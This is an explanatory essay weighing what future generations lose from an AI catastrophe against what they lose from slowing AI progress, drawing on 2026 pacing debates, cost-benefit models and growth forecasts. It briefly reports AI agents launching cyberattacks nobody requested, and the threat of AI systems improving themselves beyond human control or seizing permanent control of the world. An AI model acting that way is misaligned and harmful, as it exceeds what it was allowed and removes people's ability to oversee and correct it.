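# Future generations and AI: who bears the risk of catastrophe and who bears the cost of slower progress

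## What are the two claims about AI and future generations?

How fast people should develop artificial intelligence (AI) is partly a question about what one generation owes to later ones. Executives, investors, researchers and officials alive today set the pace, but many of the people who will live with the result are children, and many more have not been born. Two claims about these later people recur in the debate. The first is that they bear the loss if someone builds a catastrophically dangerous AI system and nobody stops it in time. The second is that they bear the loss if people slow AI down now, because the losses from slower progress compound over generations. Both claims can be true, since they concern different mistakes, and the disagreement is about which loss is greater.

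The case for worrying most about catastrophe is that an existential catastrophe is irreversible. It would mean human extinction, or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects that leaves survivors. By contrast, humanity could develop AI a decade late and still get much of what AI has to offer. In an existential catastrophe, people alive at the time would lose the rest of their lives, and everything later people would have had would be lost too. Those later people could vastly outnumber the people alive now. The generation that took the risk would already have enjoyed some of AI's benefits.

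The case for worrying most about delay rests on compound growth. Discoveries lead to later discoveries, and even a small shortfall in growth leaves incomes further behind each year it lasts. If income per person grows at 2% a year, it reaches about 7.2 times its starting level after a century; at 1.5% it reaches about 4.4 times, leaving people 39% poorer. AI might change growth by much more than half a percentage point. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review what economic models imply if AI can do essentially all work, and conclude that automating production alone, to the point where machines can make more machines, would have dramatic effects. If they are right, a needless slowdown could leave later people much poorer than they would have been, and nobody could identify the particular discoveries that were never made.

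Both claims assume that people alive today make the choice and that later generations cannot take part in it. Someone born in 2090 cannot vote, sue, bargain or refuse now, and cannot contradict either side when it speaks for them. Both claims also assume that the welfare of future people gives us a reason to act now. An appeal to future generations therefore favours neither side until somebody compares the losses from catastrophe with the losses from slower progress.

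### Who decides and who pays

Suppose an inspector tells a town council that an old bridge may have cracks. If the council keeps the bridge open and it falls, the drivers on it die. If the council closes it and it was sound, shops on the far bank lose customers and commuters lose an hour a day. Economists use the word *incidence* for who bears a burden, as distinct from who makes the decision that causes it. Here the council decides, though its members may never use the bridge, and the burden falls on drivers in one case and on shopkeepers and commuters in the other.

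A *missed danger* means going ahead with an AI system that turns out to be catastrophic, like keeping open a bridge that then falls. A *false alarm* means slowing or stopping AI that would have been safe, like closing a sound bridge.

A false alarm is harder to detect with AI than with the bridge. After closing the bridge, engineers can examine the steel and find out whether the danger was real. If governments slow AI down, researchers use the time to make it safer, and nothing terrible happens, people may never learn whether the faster course would have ended badly. Going ahead would teach people more, but they may learn it too late. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, a Financial Times column from the autumn of 2026, distinguishes three ways going ahead could turn out. The worries may prove exaggerated. There may be a disaster that people survive and learn from, as when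 governments tightened drug regulation in the 1960s after thalidomide. Or something catastrophic may happen. Learning from mistakes works in the second case, and much of the argument for early caution comes from the fear that it will never occur.

### Three groups of later people

The phrase "future generations" covers people in quite different positions, and it helps to separate them.

*Young people already alive* are the simplest case, because they are particular people who exist whatever anyone decides about AI. A child who is five in 2026 will be 79 in 2100 and could suffer from either mistake.

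*People born on either course* are those who make up later generations, whether AI comes quickly or slowly, as long as humanity survives. There will be a population in 2100 in both cases, but it will be richer in one than in the other. The individuals may also differ, because a policy that changes where people work and whom they meet also changes who has children with whom, and when.

*Possible people* will exist only if humanity survives. If everyone dies in 2050, nobody is born in 2080. Whether that is a loss to the people who would have been born, or a loss at all, is a question in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist.

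The two claims mostly concern different people, because how we classify a future generation depends on which outcomes we compare. If we compare a fast and a slow course that both end well, the people of 2100 are people who will be born on either course. If we compare survival with extinction, they are possible people. Slowing AI because of a false alarm would therefore mainly harm the young and people who will be born anyway, while most of the loss from extinction, if it counts as a loss, would fall on possible people. A collapse that leaves survivors is different, since people would go on being born into it.

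### Expected value, consumption and welfare

Nobody knows in advance which mistake they are about to make, so most attempts to compare the two use expected value, which is the sum of the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Let V be the value of the whole future if AI arrives quickly and safely, and suppose a catastrophe leaves nothing of value. If the chance of catastrophe on the fast course is p, that course has an expected value of (1 − p)V. If the slow course has a chance of catastrophe q and loses a share c of the future's value to delay, its expected value is (1 − q)(1 − c)V. The slow course is better when (1 − q)(1 − c) is greater than 1 − p. As an illustration, if slowing down cut the risk from 3% to 2%, it would be worth doing as long as delay lost less than about 1% of the future's value. Real values of p and q are judgements, since there is no record of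 past AI catastrophes. Some philosophers also reject the method in cases where a tiny probability of an enormous loss would dominate the calculation.

It also matters whether value is measured as consumption or welfare. Consumption is the goods and services people use, which economists measure in money. Welfare is how well people's lives go. The two differ because extra consumption usually does less for a rich person than for a poor one. On one common assumption, doubling anyone's consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so an extra $10,000 a year does as much for someone living on $10,000 as an extra $100,000 does for someone living on $100,000. If later generations will be richer than we are even with slower AI, a forecast of their losses in dollars will overstate their losses in welfare. This correction doesn't apply as directly to medicine, where slower progress can shorten people's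 lives, or to extinction, which takes away people's whole lives as well as their consumption.

### The 2026 dispute over pacing AI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked his industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. First, AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could move too fast for people to understand and control the results. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

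He wanted to slow development rather than halt it, giving companies "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. They would spend that time on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend. He said a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. If he is right, the value of a delay depends on when it happens and how people use it.

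Amodei counts delay as a harm. Not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits", he wrote, and he recalled that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A ten-year delay in a cure harms the people who fall ill during those ten years, most of whom are alive today or will be born soon. Someone born a century from now will have the cure either way, so they lose nothing from that delay. To show that distant generations lose as well, one must also argue that a delay now leaves them permanently worse off.

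In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked for legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. He also argued that the chance of disaster depends on how people build the technology, rather than being fixed. This means that people can partly control p and q in the notation above.

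Anthropic's own steps are small compared with the year or two that Amodei hoped for. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, while Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. It has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the 14 days close to worthless. He had earlier compared the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing 50. He now thought 85 was more accurate, and he believes the driver has to stop. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objected that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful work can reduce the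 risk to an acceptable level. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes a more ambitious slowdown. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Semafor, the plan pauses frontier development for a couple of years and leaves enough AI for unprecedented economic growth. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told the site, adding that people have to avoid the risks if they want the abundance. On those terms, people would lose much less from this delay than from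 a general halt, though they could still lose a lot if most of the gains from AI come only with superintelligence. The plan also requires a level of trust or verification between rival governments that Semafor's writer compares to a fairy tale.

The White House has refused to slow AI development. In mid-September, President Donald Trump said "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, and he called the executives' warnings a hoax. His former AI adviser David Sacks suspected an attempt to use regulation to lock in the leading companies' advantage, and said that any company frightened by its own models was free to slow down on its own. On 29 September, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of a technology he expects to outdo the industrial revolution, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives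 urge caution* (2026).

A Czech report of 4 December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), says Trump still maintains that nobody can put the brakes on AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes a meeting between officials and the companies that had signed a White House accord on AI safety. The milestones it reports concern outside auditors, internal controls and board committees, and none of them limits the pace of development.

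This disagreement matches the two claims only roughly. Amodei and Kokotajlo want later generations to have the benefits of AI and think caution is the way to secure them. Trump's argument is mainly about China and has little to do with the welfare of people in 2100. Amodei shares part of that worry. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Much of the political disagreement is therefore about whether slowing down would work, and relatively little is about how to value the future.

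Comparing the two losses requires answering three questions. How large is each loss, counting how many people it affects and how long it lasts? How much weight should each get, given that some people would discount a loss because it comes later, and some deny that never existing is a loss to anyone? And does slowing down reduce the danger? If slower progress leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged, or raises it by letting a less careful developer take the lead, later generations lose the benefits of faster progress without becoming any safer.

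## Who bears the loss if AI causes a catastrophe?

If AI caused human extinction in 2060, everyone alive then would lose the years they had left, which might be eighty for a child and perhaps five for someone in old age. Some of these people have not been born yet, so a missed danger can kill people who had no part in the decision. But nobody would be born after 2060, so nobody in 2100 would be poorer or less free as a result. The people who might have lived then would never exist, and nobody would experience their absence, whether or not it counts as a loss.

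When a catastrophe leaves survivors, part of the loss falls on people born later. An AI-assisted war or pandemic might kill most of humanity, and the survivors' descendants might never rebuild. Alternatively, AI systems or a small group of people who command them might take control of the world and keep it, perhaps without killing many people. In both cases, people born afterward would live worse lives than people born at that time would otherwise have lived. The longer the damage lasts, the more of it falls on them. If humanity lost control for 300 years, nearly everyone who lived under the new order would have been born after it began.

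The claim that future generations bear the loss from a missed danger is literally true only if the catastrophe leaves survivors. People would then live with the damage, but the claim would still need qualifying because a collapse would also change which individuals are born.

The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026) is the text of a lecture that Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, gave at the University of Tasmania in May 2026. Leigh writes the value of the future as

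W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

Here u(c_t) is the welfare people get from consumption at time t, and ρ is the rate at which later welfare counts for less. S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. The integral adds up welfare from now on, and E takes the expected value of that sum. A recession or a war lowers c_t temporarily, but extinction sets S_t to 0 permanently, which removes all later welfare from the sum.

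Leigh says that an unrecoverable collapse might belong in the same category as extinction. That makes sense for measuring the total loss, but it obscures who bears it. After a collapse, S_t would still be 1 because people would still exist, living on very low consumption. A permanent loss of human control might not show up in the formula at all if people were well fed, since u depends only on consumption.

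Nobody has good evidence on how the risk divides between human extinction and a catastrophe that later generations would live through. In a survey that Leigh cites, 2,778 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, to very bad long-run results from AI. The questions grouped extinction with similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, so the answers can't be used to separate the two risks.

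### Why later people cannot protect themselves

An externality is a cost that people impose on others without paying for it. When a factory pollutes a river, the people downstream can sue the owner, pay for cleaner equipment or vote for a stricter law. Later generations can do none of this. Leigh points out that they also cannot insure against a catastrophe or pay us to prevent one, and that no market exists where they could show how much they value their survival. Their interests affect policy now only to the extent that living people care about them.

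He argues that this leads to too little spending on safety. People acting for themselves will spend another dollar on prevention only if it brings them at least a dollar of benefit. If that dollar would also bring three dollars of benefit to people who cannot contribute, society should keep spending well past the point where private spenders stop.

Leigh gives four further reasons for underspending on AI safety, all of which would apply even if people cared only about those now alive. A country that makes AI safer protects every other country, so each government is tempted to let the others pay. Companies earn money from more capable systems, while much of the benefit of safety research goes to their rivals and the public. Unlike the risk of house fires, the risk from AI can't be estimated from a long record. And politicians get little credit for preventing a disaster. Low spending on AI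 safety is therefore weak evidence that the present generation is neglecting its descendants in particular, because it may be neglecting itself as well.

The reason for counting harm to later people as an externality also differs between extinction and collapse. Extinction creates this externality, as Leigh says, only if the lives of possible people count, as the total view holds. After a collapse, later people would exist and have something like an ordinary claim for damages, but nobody would be left to pay it.

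### A guardian with limited powers

Wales has tried to give future generations a representative. Under the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, Welsh ministers appoint a Future Generations Commissioner, whose duties include acting as a guardian of future generations' ability to meet their needs. The Commissioner can advise public bodies, carry out research and review how well a body takes account of the long term, and can require the body to hand over information during a review. The office's web page, *Reviewing how public bodies protect future generations*, describes these reviews as among its strongest powers.

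A public body must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations of a review, unless it is satisfied that it has good reason not to or chooses another way of dealing with the matter. In either case it must publish its reasons. The sections of the Act on the Commissioner's functions include no power to veto a decision. Derek Walker holds the post until 2030, according to the Commissioner's *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026). He made 46 recommendations to ministers in his 2025 report, and the Welsh Government (2026) published a table of responses to them.

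In November 2026 Walker called on the Welsh Government to stop approving new AI data centres until it had issued national guidance, as Price reported in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*. He was concerned about energy, water, the climate and the people living nearby, and did not raise catastrophic risk. He also said that Wales should welcome responsible investment in AI. Walker could not impose the pause, and his power to review covers public bodies but not the companies that build the most capable systems.

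### What living people would pay to protect themselves

Extinction would kill everyone alive, so even people who don't care about future generations have a reason to prevent it. Economists measure the strength of that reason with the *value of a statistical life*, which they estimate from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. In an example from the newsletter Platypus Economics, 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to save, on average, one life. US government agencies use a figure of about $10 million or more. By that standard, airbags are well worth their cost, since Americans spend about $6 billion a year on them and they save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life.

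The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applied this reasoning to AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). The spending would protect all of a person's remaining decades, so it makes sense to spread it over time. If the danger is ten to twenty years away, Jones suggests that spending 5% to 10% of income a year could be appropriate. That range doesn't yet account for how well the spending works.

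Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. He has since gone on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, though according to Platypus Economics he wrote the paper before that.

The method may not work for risks this large. The underlying evidence usually concerns risks of around 1 in 10,000, and people's willingness to pay may not rise in proportion when the risk is a hundred times larger, if only because they run out of money. The result also depends heavily on the value placed on a life. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how Richard Posner, an American judge, valued extinction when considering whether a particle accelerator was worth its risks. He valued each life at $50,000, one two-hundredth of Jones's figure, based on what people pay to avoid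 very improbable deaths.

### Jones's model

In Jones's model a typical person has income y and divides it between consumption c and spending on safety x. At the end of a period of several years, humanity either dies out, with probability δ(x), or survives. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV

where V is the welfare of the rest of their life and β discounts it, at about 1% a year, because it comes later. They should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in safety. Jones assumes that the risk falls with spending according to

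δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, and α measures how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones sets the curvature of utility, or how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer, at 2. Jones ran the model with one set of baseline values and then 10 million more times, drawing the uncertain values at random from wide ranges.

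| | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

With the baseline values, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving either the initial risk or the value of a life reduces the best level to 8.3%. If only a fifth of the risk can be removed, the best level is 5.9%. With no weight on future generations, the average across all the simulations is 8.1% of GDP. When Jones lets the initial risk range up to 10%, the average rises to 20.7%.

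In about a third of the simulations, however, the best amount to spend is nothing. These are mostly cases where the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. For example, spending is no longer worthwhile if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of the baseline 1%, or if each dollar is a fifth as effective as in the baseline.

Jones then adds what he calls modest altruism towards later people. He counts a future population the same size as today's and values each of those lives at twice the remaining life of an average living American, who is about 40 years old. That triples what is at stake. Baseline spending rises to 29.5% of GDP and the average across simulations to 18.4%, while the share of simulations with no spending falls from 33% to 15%. Jones chose the size of this adjustment rather than estimating it. To account for later people, Posner doubled his figure for the living from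 $300 trillion to $600 trillion, which he called a "crude adjustment".

All these percentages look too high, given the value of life that Jones starts from. In his baseline, people would pay about 60% of one year's GDP to eliminate all the removable risk. But spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP, and it eliminates only two-thirds of that risk. In this March 2025 draft, Jones seems to count ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost.

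If we count the cost of all ten years, the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk is above roughly 2.4%, which is still below the medians in the survey of AI researchers. It is also worthwhile at a risk of 1% if we include Jones's modest altruism, which triples the stakes and raises the 42 cents to about $1.27. With this correction, concern for later people can determine whether any spending is worthwhile when the risk is low. The simulated averages come from the same equations, so they are probably too high as well. The simpler point that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person does not depend on the model.

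### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

These calculations depend as much on how much safety a dollar buys as on the value of a life, and other writers are far more optimistic than Jones about what a dollar buys. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a package of American policies against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. Per dollar, that is more than twenty times the reduction in Jones's baseline, where spending a whole year of American GDP, around $28 trillion, lowers the risk of extinction by 0.25 points.

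They reason that, with fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in a catastrophe that killed 5 billion. Lowering the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting that by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost of the package. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive in 2025, and their share, $517 billion, is enough by itself to justify the package.

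The argument's weak point is its estimate that the package would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them, but they acknowledge that a full defence would take more detail. Most of the money would go on pandemics, with up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. On their figures, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. This small threshold supports funding research and oversight, but it does not show that slowing AI would pass the same cost-benefit test, because the main drawback of a slowdown is that people would wait longer for AI's benefits.

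Shulman and Thornley want governments to rely on this kind of cost-benefit analysis rather than on the enormous value of the future lives that extinction would prevent. If that value is overwhelming, they argue, it could justify extreme sacrifices by living people for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would reject. One can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still limit what a government may demand of them. But cost-benefit analysis gives officials a way to decide how much to do to reduce the risk.

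Some measures make sense only out of concern for future generations. The clearest example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. It would save very few of the people now alive, but it might save everyone who would come after them. Concern for future generations could also justify spending more on prevention than living people would pay for their own safety. Shulman and Thornley also include very cautious regulation of new technology among these measures, though it might deprive the present generation of better products and cures for diseases.

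They think a government could justify some of this spending by counting what citizens would give for moral reasons. If each American were willing to contribute $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year, which they consider enough for extensive refuges. They expect spending beyond that to reduce the risk only slightly, because the most effective measures would already be in place and less risk would remain. Someone who takes the total view could accept this and still want to spend more, since even a slight reduction in the risk might protect an enormous number of lives.

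Both calculations also leave out much of what later people would suffer in a catastrophe with survivors. Jones models only extinction, and Shulman and Thornley put a price on deaths. If AI systems took permanent control without killing anyone, a calculation based on deaths would include no loss. Economists could ask living people how much they would pay to prevent that, but the amount would reflect only the effect on their own remaining decades and whatever they chose to add for their descendants.

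## What do later generations lose if AI progress is slowed?

If AI would have been safe without a slowdown, slowing it leaves later generations worse off than they would have been. How much they lose depends on how much growth AI would have brought, how long incomes stay lower as a result, and how much good the extra income would have done.

### The moral case for growth

In his book *Stubborn Attachments*, the economist Tyler Cowen makes a moral case for committing to sustainable economic growth and to absolute human rights, which limit what anyone may do for the sake of growth. His summary of the book, *The Case for the Longer Term*, starts from the problem that most policies help some people and hurt others, and it is hard to weigh the gains against the losses. Cowen thinks this problem mostly disappears when the difference in wealth is large enough, because life in a much richer society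 is better for virtually everyone. For example, Denmark today is a much better place to live than Denmark in 1930. If so, we can endorse the choices that lead to a much richer society, which means sustaining faster growth.

This argument depends largely on compounding. Cowen calculates that if American growth had been one percentage point a year lower from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had the living standards of Mexico. If a country grows two percentage points a year faster, its income after 55.5 years is three times what it would otherwise have been. He also holds that a gain in well-being matters no less because it is far in the future, so our great-grandchildren's gains should weigh heavily in our decisions.

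Cowen argues for sustainable growth, and he counts leisure and the state of the environment as part of wealth. His argument therefore supports faster AI only if faster AI doesn't endanger the civilisation that would benefit from it. He says the weakest point in his argument is the possibility that progress tends to reverse itself, in which case the benefits wouldn't last.

Some advocates of faster AI make a similar argument. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, says simple growth models predict that AI able to substitute for human labour would raise growth rates tenfold or more. AI would then drive most improvements in living standards, the essay argues, and stopping it would prevent nearly all growth. It compares a pause today to pausing electricity in 1880.

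Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, bases his case largely on benefits to the billions of people already alive rather than to distant generations. AI could bring them faster medical progress, greater prosperity and a wider variety of products.

### A delay, a lower growth rate and a permanent stop

Suppose AI would make income per person grow by 10% a year, but people delay it by two years, during which incomes don't grow. Since 1/1.1² is about 0.83, people at each later date are about 17% poorer than they would have been. If incomes keep growing at 2% a year during the delay, the shortfall is about 14%. Economists call this a level loss because people remain a fixed percentage poorer once the faster growth begins, although the gap in dollars widens as the economy grows.

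A level loss need not be permanent. Suppose a delay shifts the whole growth path back by two years, and growth eventually falls from 10% to 2% because AI has automated most of what it can. The delayed economy will have two more years of fast growth after the other has slowed. It will then be two years behind at 2% growth, so its people will be about 4% poorer. If growth instead stops altogether, they will catch up completely. They may also catch up sooner if computers keep getting cheaper during the delay, since AI developers could then move faster once they start again.

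A growth-rate loss is much more damaging than a level loss, because people fall further behind every year. Over a century, income grows 2.7-fold at 1% a year and 7.2-fold at 2%, so slower growth leaves people 63% poorer. After two centuries they are 86% poorer. But a two-year delay doesn't cause this by itself. Something would have to slow discovery permanently, such as rules that slowed all later research. Cowen's examples concern differences in growth rates that last for decades. The extra year or two that Amodei wants would cause a level loss if it went as planned.

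The remaining possibility is that a pause never ends. If AI would have raised growth from 2% to 10% for thirty years, people who never got it would end up with about a tenth of the income they could have had. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that a pause now would probably be permanent. wolajacy attributes AI progress to cheaper computing, which works over the long run, and to a surge of investment, which depends on momentum and market sentiment. On this account, a pause would break the momentum and investors would leave, so only the slower effect of cheaper computing would remain. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than even a moderate existential risk.

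The argument gives a good reason to doubt that a pause would end on schedule. It is less convincing as a case for permanent loss, because cheaper computing would keep lowering the cost of starting again. AI research also recovered from funding collapses in the 1970s and late 1980s. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Robust Longterm Comparisons* that the leading figures concerned about extinction typically want developers to build AI more slowly and carefully, rather than never build it. Whether they could get a delay without a permanent stop is a political question, and later generations would lose far more if they couldn't.

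### How much growth would AI bring?

A two-year delay is serious if AI would have brought 10% growth, but most economists expect far less. Daron Acemoglu of MIT is near the bottom of the range. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that he expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, because most of the tasks exposed to it are of low value, hard to automate reliably, or both. It also cites a Wharton Budget Model projection that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu's estimates imply a total gain in American GDP of roughly 1% to 1.5% over ten years, while Goldman Sachs estimated that widespread adoption could raise global GDP by 7% over a decade.

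Estimates from international bodies fall somewhere in between. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) said AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to global growth, according to News Ghana's *IMF Projects AI Could Add 0.8 Percent to Growth* (2025). A year later it put the gain at up to 0.5 points over the medium term, according to Financial Express' *How AI could boost global growth*. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expected AI to add 0.4 to 1.2 points a year to its members' productivity growth.

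Karger and colleagues also surveyed economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in each group expected American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in government and private forecasts. If AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, which the economists on average considered 14% likely, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute explains in a post with the same title as the paper that the extra point would make the American economy 25% larger by 2050. The economists were very uncertain about growth in this scenario, with a typical 80% range of 1% to 7%. Their long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

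People who build or closely follow AI often expect far more. Amodei has predicted that American growth will rise from 2% to between 10% and 15%, according to The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust*. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30% by 2040. The table applies a two-year delay to each estimate, on the assumption that ordinary growth continues during the delay and that people never recover the two years of extra growth from AI.

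| Forecast | AI's effect on growth | How much poorer a two-year delay leaves people |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 0.1 points a year | 0.2% |
| IMF, October 2026 | Up to 0.5 points a year | Up to 1% |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% in total over ten years | 1.3% |
| OECD | 0.4 to 1.2 points a year | 0.8% to 2.3% |
| Surveyed economists, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% growth instead of 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Amodei | 10% to 15% growth instead of 2% | 14% to 21% |
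| Bayesian Investor | 30% growth instead of 2% | 38% |

Past growth gives one reason to doubt the high forecasts. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises an article by Jones, the economist whose model of safety spending appeared earlier. Jones points out that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. Computing power has become roughly 100 million times more abundant since the early 1970s, and growth has stayed about the same.

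This record can also support the opposite side. Conversable Economist suggests that Americans may have needed all of these inventions just to keep growth at 2%. If AI is the next such invention, stopping it could push growth below 2%. Later generations would then lose out from slower growth, even if AI would never have raised growth above its usual rate.

Another reason for doubt is that production depends on many tasks that can't easily replace one another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". Suppose AI could do, in unlimited amounts, all the tasks that now account for a share s of GDP. In their model, GDP would rise by a factor of

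(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily people can substitute the output of one task for another's. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3 and attribute about a third of GDP to cognitive work. On those values, unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by just under a fifth. The result is very sensitive to σ, though: at 0.75, GDP would more than triple.

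Jones and Tonetti then simulate futures in which AI automates research as well as production. If automation continues at its historical pace, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its previous trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor objects that automation will happen sooner than they allow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

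Weak links also affect how long the loss from a delay lasts. If people always have to do 5% of tasks and σ is 0.3, unlimited automation of the rest makes output about 3.6 times as large. After that, growth falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. A two-year delay then eventually leaves people only about 1% poorer, even if it caused large losses during the boom.

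The benefits and dangers of AI may also arrive at different times. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links slow the benefits but may speed up the risks, since damage to a single link can do great harm. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI has transformed the rest of the economy. In that case, most of the growth would go to people other than those exposed to the early dangers.

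The surveyed economists expected modest growth for more practical reasons. Electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, power plants and data centres take years to build, and the population is ageing. The effects so far are also hard to interpret. The IMF estimates that AI-related investment added half a percentage point to American growth in 2025, according to Gulf News' *IMF says AI could transform economic policy* (2026), but spending on data centres counts towards GDP even if they never make anyone more productive. Financial Express reported that an IMF official told Reuters the evidence of gains in overall productivity was "much less" than the investment might suggest. The OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, said businesses made limited use of AI in their core work.

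This gap between what AI can do and what businesses do with it affects when the losses from a slowdown would occur. If governments paused the training of more capable models, companies could still spend years putting existing ones to use. Incomes might hardly suffer at first, and the main loss would come later, from the delay in more capable systems.

### From income to welfare

The welfare people lose when their income falls depends on how rich they are and on the curvature of utility, η. When η is 1, welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When η is 2, the value Jones used in his model of safety spending, welfare equals a constant minus 1/c, where c is consumption, so each doubling adds half as much welfare as the one before.

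If η is 1, the two-year delay that leaves everyone 17% poorer reduces welfare by the same amount at every later date, a little over a quarter of what people gain from a doubling of consumption. If η is 2, the welfare loss is inversely proportional to consumption. It then halves about every seven years if consumption keeps growing at 10% a year, although people remain 17% poorer throughout.

The pattern is more surprising for a growth-rate loss. In the table, consumption starts at today's level and grows by either 2% or 1% a year. The last column shows the loss as a share of the welfare a person could gain by going from today's consumption to unlimited wealth, a gain that is finite when η is 2.

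| Years from now | How much poorer people are with 1% growth | Welfare loss if η = 1, in doublings of consumption | Welfare loss if η = 2, as a share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 0.4 | 19% |
| 70 | 50% | 1.0 | 25% |
| 100 | 63% | 1.4 | 23% |
| 200 | 86% | 2.8 | 12% |

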